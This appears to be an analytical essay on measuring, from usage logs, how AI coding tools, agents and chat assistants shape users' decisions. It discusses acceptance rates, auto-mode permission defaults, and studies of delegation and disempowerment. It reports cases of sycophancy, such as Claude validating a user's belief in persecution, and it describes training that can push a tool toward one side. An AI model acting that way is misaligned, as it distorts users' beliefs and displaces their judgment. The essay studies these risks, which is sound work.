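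Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that a company could raise its acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the user accepts the first. If users accept 27 of 100 whole suggestions, the rate is 27%. With the suggestions cut in half, they would accept 54 halves and reject 73, so the rate would rise to 43% even though the same code goes into the program.

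When suggestions express opinions, the same kind of training could unintentionally bias a tool toward one side. Suppose a writing tool can suggest a sentence for or against a proposal. 60% of writers would accept the sentence in favour, 40% would accept the one against, and the tool cannot predict which writers are which. Under Cursor's simplified scoring, the sentence in favour would average 0.35 and the one against 0.15. Training would therefore push the tool to show everyone the sentence in favour, including the 40% who prefer the other. If the tool could predict each writer's side, it would score higher by agreeing with everyone, which is a form of sycophancy.

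### What an acceptance does not show

Programmers who accept a suggestion may be using the tool in very different ways. De Moor and colleagues cite earlier research that distinguishes programmers who know what they want and use suggestions to get there faster from programmers who are exploring possible approaches. When programmers know what they want, the accepted line may be exactly what they were about to type, so the tool saves time without changing any decision. When they are exploring, the suggestion may settle the design of the program.

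Users may accept a suggestion just to read it more easily. Lightspeed's users deleted 18% of the suggestions they had accepted, and Sahoo and colleagues suspect that some users accepted them because the grey preview was hard to review. Some programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study similarly accepted code first and checked it later. ZoomInfo's rate is also ambiguous because accepting part of a suggestion counts as much as accepting all of it, and one line counts as much as a hundred.

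A rejected suggestion can still affect the result. A programmer might reject code that stores results in a file because they dislike the details, then write their own version that also uses a file. The log records a rejection, although the idea came from the tool. Rejected suggestions may also influence opinions. In the autocomplete experiments, attitudes reportedly shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions.

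Stricter definitions of acceptance do not solve this, because a measure of how much text survives can miss cases in which the user followed the tool's idea. Sahoo and colleagues counted 1,710 accepted suggestions as rejections because users had later changed the name of the module, the part of an Ansible script that determines what it does. Yet in 346 of these cases, the user had only replaced the module's full name with its short name, often leaving the rest nearly untouched. In at least 211 others, the user had reorganised the script, probably prompted by the suggestion.

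An acceptance rate of 30% doesn't show how much the assistant's leanings affect users. They may have no effect if people accept only what they would have written anyway, or a large effect if people accept suggestions on the decisions that matter and type the routine parts themselves. A fall in the rate is just as ambiguous, because users might be thinking harder or the tool might be interrupting them with worse suggestions.

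### What logs would have to record

Existing logs are detailed. Those that Jiang and colleagues used contain the code before the cursor, the suggestion, the time it took to appear, the user's decision, any later edits and the code written in between. But they don't show what the same kind of user would have done if the suggestion had favoured something else.

To measure how much a tool's suggestions shift users' choices, a company would have to randomise the suggestions for some choices that have more than one suitable option. Suppose programmers can store data in either of two suitable formats, A and B, and the tool randomly suggests one to each person. A month later, 58% of the people who saw suggestions for A are using A, compared with 46% of those who saw suggestions for B. Suggesting A instead of B therefore raised the use of A by 12 percentage points. This calculation has to include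 everyone assigned to receive suggestions, whether or not they accepted any, and use the format in the finished program, regardless of who typed it.

The effect would show how often the lean changed the outcome, but not whether people had used their judgment. Assessing that would also require logging whether they had already started on one format, whether they looked at the alternative, and how long each suggestion was visible. Occasionally asking people which format they plan to use, before they see the first suggestion, would give a baseline, though it might also make them think harder than usual. A third group without suggestions would show what people choose unaided.

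An experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5 percentage points, if choices are split fairly evenly. JetBrains' larger test was large enough, with 1,740 people in one group and 1,771 in the other. JetBrains and GitHub already assign users to different versions at random, so they would mainly need to vary which way the suggestions lean and measure a different outcome.

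Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Al Awad and colleagues kept no code, and JetBrains collected code for its experiments only from its own staff. Leaving code out of the logs protects users, but typing speeds and accepted suggestions cannot show which format someone chose. The editor could identify the choice on the user's computer and send the company only an "A" or a "B".

For political or personal writing, even that would not be enough, because the test would deliberately steer users' opinions, and a company should do that only to people who have agreed to it. Withholding suggestions from a random group would be less intrusive, but it would measure the effect of having the assistant at all, not the effect of its lean.

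## Logs of chats and agents: what users delegate and approve

An inline suggestion takes effect only when the user accepts it, but an agent can edit files, run commands and send messages on its own. Its developer therefore has to set a default for whether it asks before each step. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works, rather than treating autonomy as an inevitable result of growing capability.

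### Approving each step or watching the whole

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

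These figures could mean that people become careless. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often, and even they let about 91 in 100 turns run uninterrupted. Anthropic instead sees a change in how people supervise agents, from approving every action to watching for moments when the agent needs correcting.

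The interruption rate alone doesn't show whether experienced users intervene more often than new ones, because refusing permission is also an intervention. Anthropic later reported that users refuse about 3% of permission requests. If a turn involves three requests and each refusal is independent, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. A new user could therefore intervene more often through refusals and interruptions combined than an experienced user does through interruptions alone.

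Users' reasons for interrupting are consistent with both readings. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which requires following the work. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without checking the content.

New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. Suppose a fifth of newcomers are enthusiasts who use automatic approval in 40% of sessions from the start, and the rest use it in 15%, which makes the average 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average rises to 40% although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic also notes that the default pushed newcomers towards approving each step, so part of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred all along.

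On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. This could help preserve users' judgment, since they at least learn that there is a choice, but the model selects which choices to raise and which options to list.

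Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that improved model capability was not the only cause. But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth rise.

### When the agent stops asking

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each action, blocks those that look destructive or irreversible and lets the rest go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that people paid little attention to permission requests, approving 97% of them.

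A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. In a more informative test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

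The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also defending its own product decision. But refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and low stakes cannot easily explain a decline within the same task. Fatigue is a likely cause, although testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

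Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it may be an ordinary way to ask for a revision, so the gap can't be attributed to the interface alone. But it suggests that an agent could get more useful decisions from its user by asking fewer, broader questions.

By June 2026, 62% of users had already abandoned the old default by bypassing permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In the search engine experiment, by contrast, many people who wanted to switch back never got around to it. A permission request interrupts users and offers a way to stop further requests, which reminds them that an alternative exists. Auto mode gives no such reminder, so some people who would rather approve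 each step may stay with it through inattention.

Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, which extends the question beyond programming. Email, search and office software also come with AI features switched on, but good public figures on how many people turn them off seem to be lacking. The nearest comparison is between coding tools. Hardly any of Meta's engineers turned off CodeCompose, whose suggestions they could ignore, while most Claude Code users had overridden at least some permission requests, which they could not ignore. A low switch-off rate for AI summaries above search results could mean that people like them, ignore them or have never found the setting.

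Another limitation of permission requests and auto mode is that both address only whether an action is safe to carry out. In the farming trial, the code for either productivity measure was harmless, but the choice between them could reverse the result. A user or a classifier could approve both commands without anyone considering which measure was better.

### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the substantive decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and listed its meaningful decisions. It classed each one as *planning* (such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or *execution* (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run), then attributed it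 to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The model also rated each user's expertise in the task from the precision of their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in tasks, models and users. After adjusting for these, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale came with about 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41%, well below the unadjusted difference.

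More delegation was not associated with worse results. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success meant that the model classified the goal as achieved and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

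These comparisons adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, but the measures of expertise and success came from the same transcript. A user whose project is going well may sound more expert. Success means achieving what the user set out to do, so an analysis could count as a success even if the agent's leaning had determined the conclusion.

### The judgment calls inside execution

A user can make most of the planning decisions without making most of the decisions that matter. Suppose a data analysis involves ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions. At the average shares, the user makes seven of the planning decisions and eight of the execution decisions, and the agent makes the other 35. If one execution decision in ten could change the conclusion, such as how to handle missing values or which outliers to remove, the agent will make about three of those four decisions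 unless the user pays special attention to them.

This is harmless for much ordinary programming, because few people care which of two equivalent functions an agent uses, and tests can catch many mistakes. Data analysis and writing involve more open questions, and their share of Claude Code sessions grew from about 10% to 20% over the seven months.

Whether a choice counts as planning or execution can also depend on how it comes up. If an analyst says, "Use yield per hectare," the measure is part of the plan. If the analyst says, "Estimate whether the advice raised productivity," the agent may choose the measure while writing the code. The choice has the same effect on the result either way, but the analyst may notice it only in the first case.

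The person who states a decision may not be the one who determined it. In the farming trial, the agent usually named its side first, so an analyst who then told it to go ahead might get credit for a planning decision that a coin flip had effectively settled. The 70% figure could therefore overstate users' independence. It could also understate their control over execution if they had written rules for the project beforehand and the model credited Claude with following them.

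### What people bring to a chat

Most people use AI assistants through a chat window rather than a coding agent. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The Stanford University team is one of three outside groups whose research Anthropic announced in August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. The other two, at Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, had only early results at that point.

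The Stanford researchers wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only totals and summaries. For one question, Claude sorted tasks by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. Among conversations with a task to assess, 44% were "consequential", such as a delicate email to a client, and another 12% were "high-stakes", such as a contract with legal liability.

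About 37% of Claude conversations involved consequential work, since 34% had no task to assess and 56% of the rest were consequential. Anthropic summarised this as over half of conversations, which is true only of those with a task. That is still a lot of important work, especially in legal and financial guidance, where about 24% of conversations were high-stakes.

The model classified 72% of conversations as led by the human with the AI assisting, and 18% as ones where the AI worked alone or with minimal human input. The share of these largely autonomous conversations was highest for making presentations, at 59%, and was about 5% for personal medical guidance.

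People also used the output unchanged less often as the stakes rose, in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest. Substantial reworking rose from 46% to 60% at the consequential level, then fell to 52% for high-stakes tasks, where more people asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that this shift weakens oversight where it matters most, but it could equally be a sign of care, since a person who doesn't understand a contract may be wise to ask about it before changing anything.

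Users may also check output less when it looks finished. In Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, all three types of checking it measured were less common in 1,209 conversations where Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or an app, than in 8,621 others. Users may trust work that looks complete, but they may also test an app outside the chat, where the log doesn't record it.

The classifications deserve some caution. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public conversations and revised the wording until the model agreed with their own labels on all ten. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier with only 74% accuracy would get a perfect score about one time in 20, and a perfect score is easier to get on the conversations used to revise the question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model forced to choose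 a category will pick one even when a conversation contains little evidence. The question about stakes reduced this problem by allowing "not applicable".

"Human-led" also describes the conversation, not necessarily the decision that follows. A person can lead a conversation by asking ten questions about a treatment, then do exactly what Claude recommends. The low share of autonomous conversations about personal medical guidance is therefore weak evidence of whether people make up their own minds.

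### Conversations that could displace judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly for signs of lost judgment in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A log rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each:

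| Potential | What could happen | Example of the severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI distorts what the user believes | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to it | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

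Counting how much people delegate doesn't measure whether their actions match their values. Someone who asks an AI to draft a comment opposing a development in a forest loses nothing if the comment expresses what they think. But if it misstates their view and they submit it anyway, their action no longer matches their values, even though they could have written the comment themselves.

Severe cases were rare. The most common form, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development.

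Reality distortion came most often from sycophancy, as when Claude validated a user's belief that relatives or officials were persecuting them. Action distortion more often involved complete scripts. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word.

The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred, from reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and from action distortion in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because people may never notice the harm or return to report it. But false alarms could also make the rates too high. The 0.018% corresponds to about 270 conversations, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would produce about 150 false alarms.

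More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this is a loose test because the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues studied satisfaction in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but below average where they had acted against their values. The lower ratings are probably because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret.

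People choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging answer. Still, training a model on such ratings could reward conversations that undermine users' judgment. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, an Anthropic *preference model*, which scores possible answers during training, neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, close to the release of two new Claude models. Greater capability might be a cause, but the rise continued over several months, and the people leaving ratings may have changed. Users may also have complained less about simple failures as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

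### Testing the default itself

Working with outside researchers can reduce a company's control over which questions researchers ask. Anthropic's agreements let the three groups publish unfavourable findings and limited the company's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Before sharing the Stanford data, Anthropic redacted or removed categories covering about 4% of conversations, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. But the researchers depended on one company's users and on that company's model to read the conversations.

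None of these studies randomly assigned the settings. The change to auto mode offers a partial substitute for random assignment. Individual and team subscribers got the new default in August, while businesses on the enterprise plan were due to get it later, so researchers could compare how each group's behaviour changed over the same weeks. If individual subscribers started rejecting fewer plans and enterprise users did not, the new default would be a plausible cause, although the two groups do different work.

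A randomised test could give new users one of three defaults: approve every action, approve only the plan, or let the agent proceed without approval. When two options are equally suitable, the agent would favour one chosen at random. If asking users to approve the plan protects their judgment, the agent's preference should have the least effect on the final choice in the plan-approval group. If users approve whatever plan the agent proposes, its preference should have about the same effect in all three groups.
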